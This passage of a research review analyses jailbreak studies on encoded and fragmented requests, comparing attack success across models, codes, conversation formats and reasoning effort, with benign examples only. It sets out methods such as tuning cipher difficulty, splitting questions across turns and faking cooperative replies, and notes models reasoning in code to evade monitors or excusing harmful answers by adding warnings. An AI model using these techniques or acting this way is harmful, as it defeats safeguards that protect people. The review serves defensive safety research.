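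That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code, because Handa and colleagues also added a sentence to each request to nudge the model towards a harmful answer. With the request left in plain English, this sentence alone jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B 66% of the time and the 70B model 48% of the time, but Gemini only 8% and GPT-4o never. Most of the small model's weakness was therefore unrelated to the easy code, which added 22 points on that model and 6 on the larger Llama, compared with 58 on Gemini and 40 on GPT-4o.

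With a familiar code that swaps letters for similar-looking characters, Llama 3.1 8B decoded only 6% of the requests, yet the judge rated 72% of its answers unsafe. These figures seem incompatible at first if a model has to decode a request before it can fulfil it.

The model most likely understood many requests that it did not fully decode. Text in this code is still partly legible, and when Handa and colleagues read some of the responses, they found models decoding part of a sentence and inferring the rest. The nudging sentence can't account for the result by itself, so something about the more legible code made the difference. On five other letter codes, Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the requests, and the judge rated between 6% and 24% of its answers unsafe.

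The judge may have contributed as well, since it had only two labels and had to assign one of them even to vague or half-relevant answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, using a judge that could also label answers partly harmful. Disguised requests succeeded 62.3% of the time if partly harmful answers counted, but only 7.1% of answers were rated fully harmful. An attack with a 72% success rate against a small model may therefore produce usable answers far less often.

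### A puzzle fitted to the model

Handa and colleagues used a fixed set of codes, which a given model could either read or not. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, used codes whose difficulty they could adjust. Their program generates a random code, teaches it to the model within the conversation and then sends the request in that code. They varied how much of the alphabet the code changed to test how a single model behaved as the code became harder.

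The tests used Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest models in the study. When the code changed only a few letters, both models understood the request and usually refused it. As the code got harder, refusals fell to zero and the attack succeeded more often. Beyond a certain point, the models could not learn the code, their answers became incoherent or empty, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. The attack worked best at medium difficulty, where the model could still follow the request but had mostly stopped refusing.

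Earlier researchers proposed that refusals disappear before comprehension does because safety training does not cover text this strange. Huang and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call computational overload. A model working in a code has to translate, compose an answer and notice harm all at once, and they suggest that hard translation leaves too little capacity for the rest. To support this, they gave four models a general-knowledge test called MMLU in code, and the scores fell steadily as the codes got harder. This shows that working in code is demanding for the models, but not that overload causes the refusals to disappear.

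Huang and colleagues also claim that "more capable models are more severely jailbroken", but their figures only partly support this. The table gives the percentage of 320 HarmBench requests on which the attack succeeded at least once. Each request was tried 20 times on the Claude models, 36 times on GPT-4o-mini and 40 times on GPT-4o. People removed the false alarms from the automatic judge's count. The last column gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

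| Model | Automatic judge only | After human check | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.8 | 82.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.2 | 78.1 | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6 | 86.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 64.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 59.1 | 9.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the Claude models, was the easiest to break. But Claude 3 Opus was harder to break than the much smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o was harder than GPT-4o-mini. The differences within each company are small, apart from Sonnet's high rate on single attempts. The human check also affected the results more than capability did, lowering GPT-4o-mini's rate by 18 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 3.

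The evidence that each model has its own best difficulty is also mixed. The code that worked best on Opus and Sonnet was harder than the one that worked best on Haiku, as the theory predicts, but the same setting worked best on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On Google's Gemini models, the attack kept improving as the code got easier and never peaked.

Part of the claim is about how harmful the answers are. A more capable model keeps more of its knowledge and reasoning when a disguise is difficult enough to jailbreak it, so its harmful answers should be more useful. This argument concerns a in the formula r × c × a and doesn't depend on success rates rising.

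### What the disguise costs newer models

A separate line of research measures how much ability a model loses under attack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answers, so refusals do not affect the result. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% of its answers right under the jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

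Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues mostly used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed or trained models to refuse these subjects, then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. Some jailbreaks hardly reduced accuracy, while others cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The loss was about as large on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B and 70B versions, which seems to count against the idea that stronger models cope better with disguised requests.

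*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, suggests the opposite. It tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking time. Most of Opus's loss came from one set of questions, on planning gene-cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it lost an average of about 3.5%.

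The two studies used different kinds of attack, which may explain much of the disagreement. None of the eight jailbreaks in the earlier study used a code, while 19 of the 28 in the later one did. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt around the question. If such rewriting muddles the question, even a stronger target model cannot recover the missing information. A coded question still contains all its information for any model that can read the code.

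Zhu and colleagues checked whether decoding explained the trend. They used transcripts from three of the models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to compare how well the models had decoded the questions with how precise their answers were. The correlation was strong (0.793). Claude Opus 4.5 could read at least four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Haiku's losses fit this explanation. Jailbreaks hurt the stronger models more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions that mostly needed recall, but Haiku lost between 30% and 40% on every set. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models mostly fail at the decoding stage, before the difficulty of the question can matter.

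Haiku's accuracy on the biology recall questions fell from 82.2% to 55.1% under the jailbreaks. These questions have four possible answers, so guessing should give about 25% accuracy. If Haiku did as well as usual on the questions it recovered and guessed the rest, it recovered roughly 53% of them. The same calculation gives 97% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Both figures average over all the jailbreaks, including the nine that use no code, so Haiku's recovery rate on the codes alone was probably lower.

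Telling weaker models to decode a disguised request before answering it was of little use. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. The phrasing that most often worked best for Opus 4.6 told it to decode the whole message first and then answer, while for Haiku 4.5 it was a plain request for the answer. Haiku, the weaker model, apparently could not carry out the extra step well enough to benefit from it.

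Some codes remained hard for every model. The losses also grew with the amount of text that a jailbreak added, but not with how unusual that text was. The amount of text may matter for split requests as well, since Yang and colleagues' attack often worked less well when they split the question at every word.

Even a strong model can perform much worse under a jailbreak when the task is demanding enough. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended, agentic biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. At first, the model decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain English, which a monitor would easily have caught. When the researchers told it to stay in code throughout, it did so only part of the time. Across nine jailbreaks, some of which didn't use a code, its scores fell by an average of 40%.

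Reading a cipher and reasoning in it also seem to be different abilities. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models that translate a cipher accurately still reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in it. Some of the jailbreak tax is therefore a loss in *a* rather than *r*.

All these figures come from one company's models and from harmless questions, and they don't measure how often the models would refuse. Anthropic's current filters stop most of the 28 jailbreaks. The study is evidence that stronger models recover more of what an attacker disguises, but not that they are easier to attack.

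### From codes to fragments

Poor comprehension does not always protect a model. *SpeechJBB* (2026) compares how nine models respond to spoken requests in one language and in a mix of two. Mixing languages made harmless requests harder for the models to understand, yet the success rate for harmful requests rose from 16.39% to 20.92%. Only harmful answers on the right topic counted as successes, so misunderstanding cannot have produced the rise, and mixing languages must have weakened refusals more than it weakened comprehension. A model that reasons very badly can still follow a simple harmful request. Flamingo, one of the nine, solved only 6.3% of a set of spoken school mathematics problems but had a jailbreak rate of 25.4%.

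Whether a weak model fails on fragments should also depend on how hard the puzzle is for that model. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest target that Feng and colleagues tested, fits this pattern, since it failed on most split requests but on few of those in ordinary sentences. An attacker can choose an easier split, so failing on one puzzle doesn't make such a model resistant to disguised requests. Handa and colleagues recommend matching a code's complexity to the model's capacity, and Huang and colleagues automated the adjustment.

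These numbers can't be applied directly to split requests. A few of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested also split the question, but they combine this with a code or another trick, so the results don't isolate the effect of joining fragments. Recovering only part of a request probably helps a model less with fragments than with codes, because the missing fragment may be the one that names the subject. If so, success would fall more sharply with fragments once the puzzle becomes too hard. Gibbs and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of splitting by itself, because they sent the same encoded text whole and in parts. But the model always received the key and a final instruction to put everything together.

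## When does splitting, or the model's own writing, make a weaker model easier to jailbreak?

A weak model that cannot join fragments silently may still be able to join them in writing. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues forbade the models to write out the joined question because they expected the harmful wording to trigger a refusal. When they lifted the ban, the success rate per attempt fell by 34.43 points on GPT-4o, 23.81 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.18 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.63 on GPT-4, but rose by 1.94 points on GPT-4o-mini, the least capable of the five.

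Text that a model wrote earlier in an exchange is its *self-generated context*, and it influences the rest of the answer much as the user's words do. A joined question in that context has two opposite effects. The model doesn't have to work out the question and keep track of it while composing its answer, which raises the recovery rate, r. But the harmful wording is now in ordinary language, where safety training works best, which lowers the compliance rate, c. Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's rise to the first effect and GPT-4o's fall to the second.

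The net effect of writing depends on whether failed reassembly or refusal was limiting the attack. Suppose a weak model recovers 60% of split requests silently and 90% in writing, while its compliance falls from 90% to 80%. If every answer is usable, the success rate rises from 54% to 72%. Writing can barely improve recovery in a strong model that already recovers 98% of the requests silently. If that model's compliance falls from 70% to 30% when it sees the whole question, the success rate falls from 69% to 29%.

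Encoded requests show a similar pattern within a single model. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that written reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more resistant to the simplest encodings but less resistant to harder ones.

### Why a written step helps

A language model generates text in small units called tokens and does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it answers immediately, it has to join all the pieces of the request within the computation for the first few tokens. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for everything that follows.

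Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a harmless puzzle, joining the last letters of the words in a name. For "Amy Brown", a model that answers directly has to find the "y" and the "n", keep them in order and produce "yn" in one go. A model that works in steps first writes that "Amy" ends in "y" and "Brown" ends in "n". It then only has to copy two letters already in the text.

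The same applies to the sourdough question if the user sends it as "keep ali", "ve sour", "dough star", "ter", "cold kit" and "chen". To answer directly, the model has to restore the words and work out how they relate before it writes the first word of its advice. If it first writes "How do I keep a sourdough starter alive in a cold kitchen?", it then only has to answer an ordinary question.

The table shows the percentage of names solved by three sizes of PaLM, a Google model. The worked examples in the prompt all used two-word names, so the longer names also tested whether the models could extend the method.

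| Parameters | Two words, answer only | Two words, with steps | Three words, with steps | Four words, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.6 | about 18 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 62 billion | 6.8 | about 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 billion | 7.6 | about 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

The steps help only if they come before the answer. LaMDA, another Google model, solved 5.8% of the two-word names without steps, 77.5% with steps before the answer, and none with steps after it.

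Writing out steps helped the smallest PaLM model least, which complicates the idea that writing makes up for a model's weakness. A model has to carry out the steps correctly to benefit from them, and the smallest model could not do so on longer names. The largest model gained the most because even it could hardly solve the puzzle without written steps. If the fragments were easy enough for a strong model to join without writing, mid-ability models should gain the most from written steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to gain much on difficult codes, since telling it to decode the whole message first seldom helped.

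Small models have improved since 2022, and developers now train many of them to write out their reasoning, so the exact sizes in the table are out of date. The effect of length probably still holds. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), two versions of GPT-3 did about equally well at joining letters from short lists of words. As the lists grew from 4 words to 12, one version's accuracy fell much faster than the other's, even when they wrote out their steps. Two models that do equally well with four fragments may differ greatly with twelve.

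Newer models also have trouble combining things they know to answer two-step questions. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked models for facts such as the birth year of a book's author, in a format that called for an immediate answer. They measured the *compositionality gap*, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it can do each step separately. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding the same weakness in GPT-3.

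Across four kinds of task, the gap was 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 39% for the one with 405 billion, though it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. Models that reason in writing had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same generation. For two DeepSeek models, it was 41% without written reasoning and 31% with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick say they cannot tell exactly what caused o4-mini's improvement, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its models.

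Small models' mistakes on these questions resemble GPT-4o-mini's tendency to answer only part of a split request. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered nearly every individual step in 20 two-step chains, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They often stopped at the intermediate result, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

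Studies of models' inner workings suggest how this happens. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), it may retrieve the intermediate result correctly but fail to use it in later layers. Writing the result down should help, because the model can then process it again from the first layer.

The evidence from two-step questions is indirect, because they require facts from training, whereas the fragments of a split request are all in the conversation. But both tasks require a model to use an intermediate result it hasn't written down. This ability seems to improve with general progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to more accurate text prediction in base models and to some architecture changes. As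 models improve in this way, they should need the written question less.

### Is the gain for GPT-4o-mini real?

The rise of 1.94 points is small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs, but the rates they published for this test match whole numbers of attempts and questions in a single run. In that run, the attack succeeded in 837 of 945 attempts, about 18 more than the average in the main experiment. With five attempts per question, the 18 extra successes could come from as few as four questions.

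If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) would be about 1.2 points. The rise would then be 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in nine.

The attempts are not independent, however, because some questions withstood all five. Both versions used the same 189 questions, so if the same ones were hard each time, their difficulty cancels out and the standard error shrinks to about 1.1 points. If the hard questions in one version were unrelated to those in the other, it grows to about 2.0 points. These estimates assume that the questions that withstood every attempt were unbreakable and that the rest were equally hard. In every case, the rise is less than two standard errors. The falls on GPT-4o and Gemini are far too large to be due to chance.

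The test also left little room for improvement, because the attack already succeeded on 87% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and perfect reassembly could have added at most 13 percentage points. A model such as Qwen2.5-3B, which recovered perhaps 29% of split requests, would have been a much better test of whether the model's own writing helps.

A second comparison in the same paper gave the opposite result. The attack's instructions also required each reply to begin with fixed wording, which pushed the model into answering immediately. Yang and colleagues observed that Llama and GPT-4 tended not to write out the question even when allowed to, so the small changes on those two models are weak evidence about the effect of writing. The researchers then tested two more versions without the required opening, one with the ban on writing the question and one without it. The table gives the success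 rates per attempt, in percent.

| Model, with no required opening | Writing the question forbidden | Writing the question allowed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.52 | 57.99 | −11.53 |
| GPT-4o | 64.23 | 49.95 | −14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.59 | 43.92 | −8.67 |
| GPT-4 | 49.95 | 20.85 | −29.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.62 | 1.80 | −5.82 |

All five models became harder to jailbreak, including GPT-4o-mini, whose fall of 11.53 points is about five times the standard error for independent attempts. The only evidence that writing out the question makes a weaker model easier to jailbreak is therefore a small rise with one version of the instructions, and another version produced a much larger fall.

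The two-effects account can explain the reversal. With the required opening, GPT-4o-mini had little chance to refuse, so any help with reassembly could raise the success rate. Without the opening, it could write the question and then decline to answer. GPT-4o fits this explanation less well. When it was allowed to write the question, the attack succeeded less often with the required opening (32.38%) than without it (49.95%), so the opening may have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse.

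An account that can explain either a rise or a fall is hard to refute with success rates alone. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each model wrote out the question, how often the question was right, or how often the model then refused. Those counts would show whether writing raised r and lowered c, as the account requires.

### One message or a conversation

The format of the fragments affected GPT-4o-mini much more than permission to write out the question did. Yang and colleagues sent the same fragments in three formats. The first was a single message containing the instructions and all the fragments. The second was a single input containing a simulated conversation, in which the instructions and each fragment were followed by cooperative replies that the researchers had collected from their real conversations with the models. The third was the real conversation used in the main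 experiment. The table gives the success rates per attempt, in percent.

| Model | Single message | Simulated conversation | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.48 | 91.96 | 93.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.87 | 86.88 | 86.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.48 | 89.10 | 86.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.06 | 44.52 | 52.70 |
| GPT-4o | 10.86 | 17.57 | 66.81 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the single message's lower success to safeguards that react when all the fragments arrive at once. If they are right, the conversation worked on GPT-4o-mini mainly by reducing refusals. It probably didn't make the fragments easier to join, because a single message presents them together and in order, which gives the model less to keep track of. Extra turns can also cause models to lose pieces, as they did when a question was split at every word.

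The model's apparent cooperation may have reduced them. By the end of the simulated conversation, GPT-4o-mini has seemingly agreed to the instructions and accepted every fragment, and a model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text. This fits an earlier result, in which the attack succeeded on 61.62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini when the whole question was sent after the instructions, compared with 38.48% when a split question was sent in a single message. For this model, a chance to accept the instructions first may have mattered more than splitting the question.

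Against GPT-4o, however, the attack often worked only when the fragments were sent over a real conversation. Sending the whole question after the instructions, or the fragments in a single message, did not often work.

The simulated conversation has a different layout from the single message and also includes cooperative replies, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A version with the same layout but noncommittal replies would show whether apparent agreement matters.

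Another possibility is that the simulated conversation works by removing the model's chances to refuse before the end. This may explain why GPT-4o-mini's success rate was slightly higher in the simulation than in the real conversation. Replacing early refusals in the real conversation raised its rate to 88.01%, close to the simulation's 89.10%. But the same change raised GPT-4o's rate to 86.28%, while the simulation reached only 17.57%. Neither format contained early refusals, so something else must account for GPT-4o's gap of almost 69 points.

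GPT-4o may have treated the simulated conversation as text from the user and evaluated it as a whole, while GPT-4o-mini may have continued it as if the replies were its own. This weakness in the smaller model would be unrelated to joining fragments. However, the difference could also come from how OpenAI trained or filtered each model, and GPT-4 and Llama hardly responded to the format.

Llama Guard 3's errors probably cannot explain the gap between the formats, even if a conversation produces more partial answers that it counts as harmful. For GPT-4o-mini, the earlier pessimistic correction puts the real conversation at about 71%, still far above the uncorrected 38.48% for the single message.

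The simulated conversation also provides a second test of the claim that GPT-4o-mini has trouble with small fragments, this time without interference from early refusals. When the researchers split the sensitive words as well, GPT-4o-mini's success rate per attempt fell from 91.22% to 89.10%, and its rate per question fell from 98.59% to 96.83%. The same change raised both rates on Gemini and Llama and barely moved GPT-4o's. This fits Yang and colleagues' original explanation better than their main result does, in which only the rate per question fell. The extra splitting lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate per attempt by about 2 points, while presenting the fragments as a conversation instead of a single message had raised it by about 51.

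## Do models that can put the pieces together refuse what they find?

The experiments on plain-language fragments described so far combine reassembly and refusal in a single success rate. Fu and colleagues separated the two in a study released in February 2026 and revised later that year. They used fragments that were fairly easy to join, so that they could mainly test what a model did after joining them.

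They took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and presented each one in four ways. The first gave the request in full. For the other three, a Gemini model rewrote the request as short statements of fact, none of which contained the whole request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question asking the model to describe the procedure that the facts together described.

The three kinds of split require different kinds of inference. For the sourdough question, *aggregation* would use two facts that only need to be put side by side, such as a list of ingredients and a feeding schedule. A *chain* uses three facts, each referring back to the one before: mix flour and water, put that mixture somewhere warm, then feed the warm mixture every day. *Deduction* uses four facts connected by an unstated idea. Two of them might be that a starter contains live yeast and that yeast hardly grows in the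 cold. The model has to infer that the starter needs warmth before it can work out how the other two facts, about ovens and daily feeding, are relevant.

Fu and colleagues gave 15 models the facts either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books, with 1,200 prompts per model. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses, meaning those the judge scored below the maximum of 5.

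| Added text | Stated outright | Aggregation | Chain | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

Models almost always handled a harmful request safely when they could read it in one place, even in a very long text. When they had to infer the request, the average rate of safe handling fell by 44 percentage points with no added text (95% confidence interval 40 to 48) and by 53 points at both longer lengths.

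A second Gemini model checked all 300 sets of fragments. It found no fragment that contained a whole request, and judged that 98.3% of the sets added up to the original. However, 53.7% of the sets had at least one fragment that hinted at harm by itself. A model could sometimes have refused because of such a fragment without joining it to the others, so completely neutral fragments might have produced even lower safety figures.

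These fragments are much easier to use than the ones in Yang and colleagues' attack because they are complete sentences and already contain many of the details the answer needs. Even a modest model should therefore have a high recovery rate and give usable answers, so this mostly tests compliance.

### Reassembling to answer and reassembling to judge

In the control test, GPT-oss-20b reassembled 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, which covered similar subjects to the harmful ones and were split in the same three ways. But with 64,000 tokens of added text, only 40% of its responses to harmful deduction-type requests were safe.

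The model could hardly have fulfilled the request in the other 60% of responses without recovering it, so the control is needed only to interpret the 40%. If the model failed to recover at most 5% of the harmful requests too, failed reassembly explains at most 5 of those 40 percentage points. The rest must be refusals or answers that fell short of the request. This assumes that harmful requests are as easy to recover as harmless ones, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found to be nearly true for encoded text.

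The control gave the same result on GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash, which recovered 95% to 100% of the harmless requests in every condition. With 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 37% to 44% of the harmful requests, depending on the kind of split. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 2% of the aggregation and chain requests and 14% of the deduction requests.

A model can evidently combine fragments well enough to answer a request without combining them in a way that lets it judge the request. Suppose a cooking assistant is told never to suggest anything with nuts, because the user is allergic. It then receives three facts: the cake has a marzipan filling, the filling should be five millimetres thick, and the cake should rest overnight. The assistant can write a good recipe by putting these in order and copying the word "marzipan". To notice the problem, it would have to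 consider that marzipan is made from almonds, which it doesn't need to do to write the recipe.

*Reassembling to answer* only requires understanding how each piece connects to the next, and the recovery rate r measures it. *Reassembling to judge* requires deciding what the whole request is for and comparing that with what the model should refuse. When a model fails to do this, c rises.

The surrounding text also affected safety. When Fu and colleagues replaced the old books with neutral background on the topic of the request, the share of safe responses rose by 11 percentage points at 4,000 tokens and 32 at 64,000. They think related text makes the fragments' purpose clearer, while unrelated text hides it. But related text could also make the fragments harder to pick out, and a response that missed them would count as safe.

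### Weaker and stronger siblings

The second prediction requires that judging take more capability than answering. If so, the weaker of two models from the same developer should be less safe on these requests. The table compares three such pairs by their percentage of safe responses, averaged over the three kinds of split. The maths score comes from LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers.

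| Model | Maths score | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 1341 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1389 | 91.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1397 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1427 | 80.7 | 60.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1477 | 27.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1483 | 35.3 | 15.0 | 14.7 |

Only the Gemini pair fits the prediction at every length. But Flash was also less safe than Pro when a long text stated the request outright. At 64,000 tokens, Flash fulfilled 45% of those requests, compared with 4% for Pro, so inference doesn't explain all of Flash's weakness.

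In the other two pairs, the stronger model was slightly safer with no added text and less safe in long texts. Sonnet's 6-point lead with no added text could be chance, but Haiku's 19-point lead at 64,000 tokens is too large to be chance. Haiku may have led partly because it failed to find some fragments in the longer texts. Fu and colleagues did not run the control on either Claude model, so this can't be ruled out. Missed fragments can't explain GPT-oss-20b's lead over the larger GPT-oss model, because both recovered nearly all the harmless requests.

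The reversal in the GPT-oss pair depends on the requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the larger model was 5 points safer than the smaller one with no added text and 5 points less safe at 64,000 tokens. But when Fu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 HarmBench requests, the larger model was safer in all nine combinations of split and length. At 64,000 tokens, its safety was between 68% and 71%, and the smaller model's was between 51% and 65%.

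The distance between fragments can also change which GPT-oss model is safer. With 16,000 tokens of added text, the larger model was safer when the fragments were next to each other (79% to 70%), but the smaller one was safer when they were spread out (67% to 58%). The larger model seems better at recognizing what the fragments mean together, but only when they are side by side. Fu and colleagues caution that this experiment cannot show whether retrieval, reconstruction or judgment explains the difference.

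Across all 15 models, capability poorly predicted safety on inferred requests. The correlation between maths score and safety was −0.16 with no added text and −0.23 at 64,000 tokens, and with so few models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The developer mattered far more. With no added text, GPT-5.2 was safe on 85% of inferred requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8%, although their maths scores differ by only 9 points.

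GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the claim that weak models resist by accident, had the lowest maths score of the 15. It responded safely to about a third of the inferred requests with no added text, 10 points more than GPT-4.1, a more capable OpenAI model. Failed reassembly may explain the difference, but again there is no control. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled about two-thirds of the requests, so it must have recovered at least that many, and any accidental protection covered at most the remaining third.

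Fu and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on reasoning generated by its R1 model. It averaged 34.2% safety on inferred requests, lower than the average of the 15 models at any length. It must have reassembled at least 65.8% of the requests, since it fulfilled that share. A model with 7 billion parameters is therefore large enough to join fragments of this kind.

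That result shouldn't be attributed to size alone, because training can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training models to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics raised the success rate of attacks from less than 5% to between 60% and 95%. The retrained models could still label the same requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy when asked to classify them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has had a lot of reasoning training, so it may comply because of how DeepSeek trained it, not because it is too weak to recognise harm.

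*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of requests in different languages, points to the same difference in safety training. It measured how often models recovered a request's goal and how often they gave harmful answers. Better recovery correlated with more harmful answers among six open-weight models (0.42) and with fewer among closed models (−0.39), though the closed-model result was not statistically significant. Better understanding may make a model more dangerous if its refusals are weak and safer if they are strong. The study could not separate the effect of safety training from the effects of model size, training data or the providers' filters.

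### The effect of reasoning for longer

Comparisons between models always mix the effects of capability and training. Fu and colleagues avoided this by varying how long a single model reasoned. The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and changing the setting doesn't alter their size, knowledge or safety training. The table gives GPT-oss-120b's average safety on inferred requests, in percent.

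| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 | 12 | about 50 |
| Medium | 91 | 40 | 220 |
| High | 92 | 63 | 599 |

Reasoning effort affected safety much more than model size did. At 64,000 tokens, raising effort from low to high increased safety by 51 points, while the two GPT-oss models differed by only 8 points at medium effort.

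At the low setting, with 64,000 tokens of added text, the model fulfilled 88% of the harmful requests, so it must have found and joined the fragments at least that often. A few dozen tokens of reasoning were usually enough for the model to reassemble a request and answer it, but not to judge whether it should. This result strongly supports the idea behind the second prediction, because limited reasoning made the model less safe without stopping it from understanding the request. It is not direct evidence about small models, since a large model that reasons briefly still has all its knowledge.

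In GPT-oss-20b, failures to recognise harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0% as reasoning effort increased. Several published transcripts show how the model's reasoning changed. In one, the facts described how to exploit a software flaw. At low effort, the model summarised the facts in a couple of lines and began answering without considering whether it should. At medium effort, it recalled a policy against helping with wrongdoing but decided that an educational treatment was acceptable. At high effort, it went back and forth over the policy, concluded that hacking instructions were forbidden, and refused.

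Fu and colleagues took their categories for these failures from a study of ordinary jailbreak prompts, which found quite a different pattern. In that study, *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 2,000 such prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. More than half of these reversals came from the assumption that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable.

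Splitting a request therefore seems to cause a different failure from most jailbreaks. Both people and models can usually detect the harm in an ordinary jailbreak prompt. A split request has no single harmful passage, so a model that reasons briefly may never check whether the whole request is harmful. However, the two studies used different models, so splitting may not fully explain the difference.

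Fu and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps because a model has a limited reasoning budget, and working out a complicated request leaves less of it for noticing harm. Huang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, computational overload, for encoded requests. At low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b was safe on 31% of aggregation requests, 29% of chains and 21% of deductions. At high effort, it was safe on about 80% of both aggregation and deduction requests, so deduction, the most complicated kind, improved the most.

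Other research shows that reasoning models do struggle with several tasks at once. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) selected tasks that models had solved in all three attempts, then gave the models several of these together. Accuracy dropped on all but two datasets, whose tasks needed little reasoning. Neither the length of the text nor the format of the answers explained the drop. It was largest for models distilled from R1, a group that includes R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

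The transcripts fit the budget explanation less well. At low effort, the model solved the puzzle in a few lines and stopped, without using up its reasoning. The three kinds of split also differ in the number of fragments and the links between them, so Fu and colleagues do not attribute the differences in safety to reasoning depth alone.

A simpler explanation is that models can recognise most of the harm but often don't check for it unless prompted. Fu and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Average safety rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2, and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers.

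On 100 harmless but sensitive questions, the instruction raised the refusal rate from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, so it may simply have made these models more suspicious of everything. GPT-4.1's rate fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%, so general suspicion can't explain its large gain. Tests with video show a similar gap between ability and behaviour. In *V-DEAL* (2026), six models identified a video's harmful intent in about 90% of cases when tested on this, so failure to recognise harm cannot fully explain their unsafe answers.

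### Does extra reasoning help every model?

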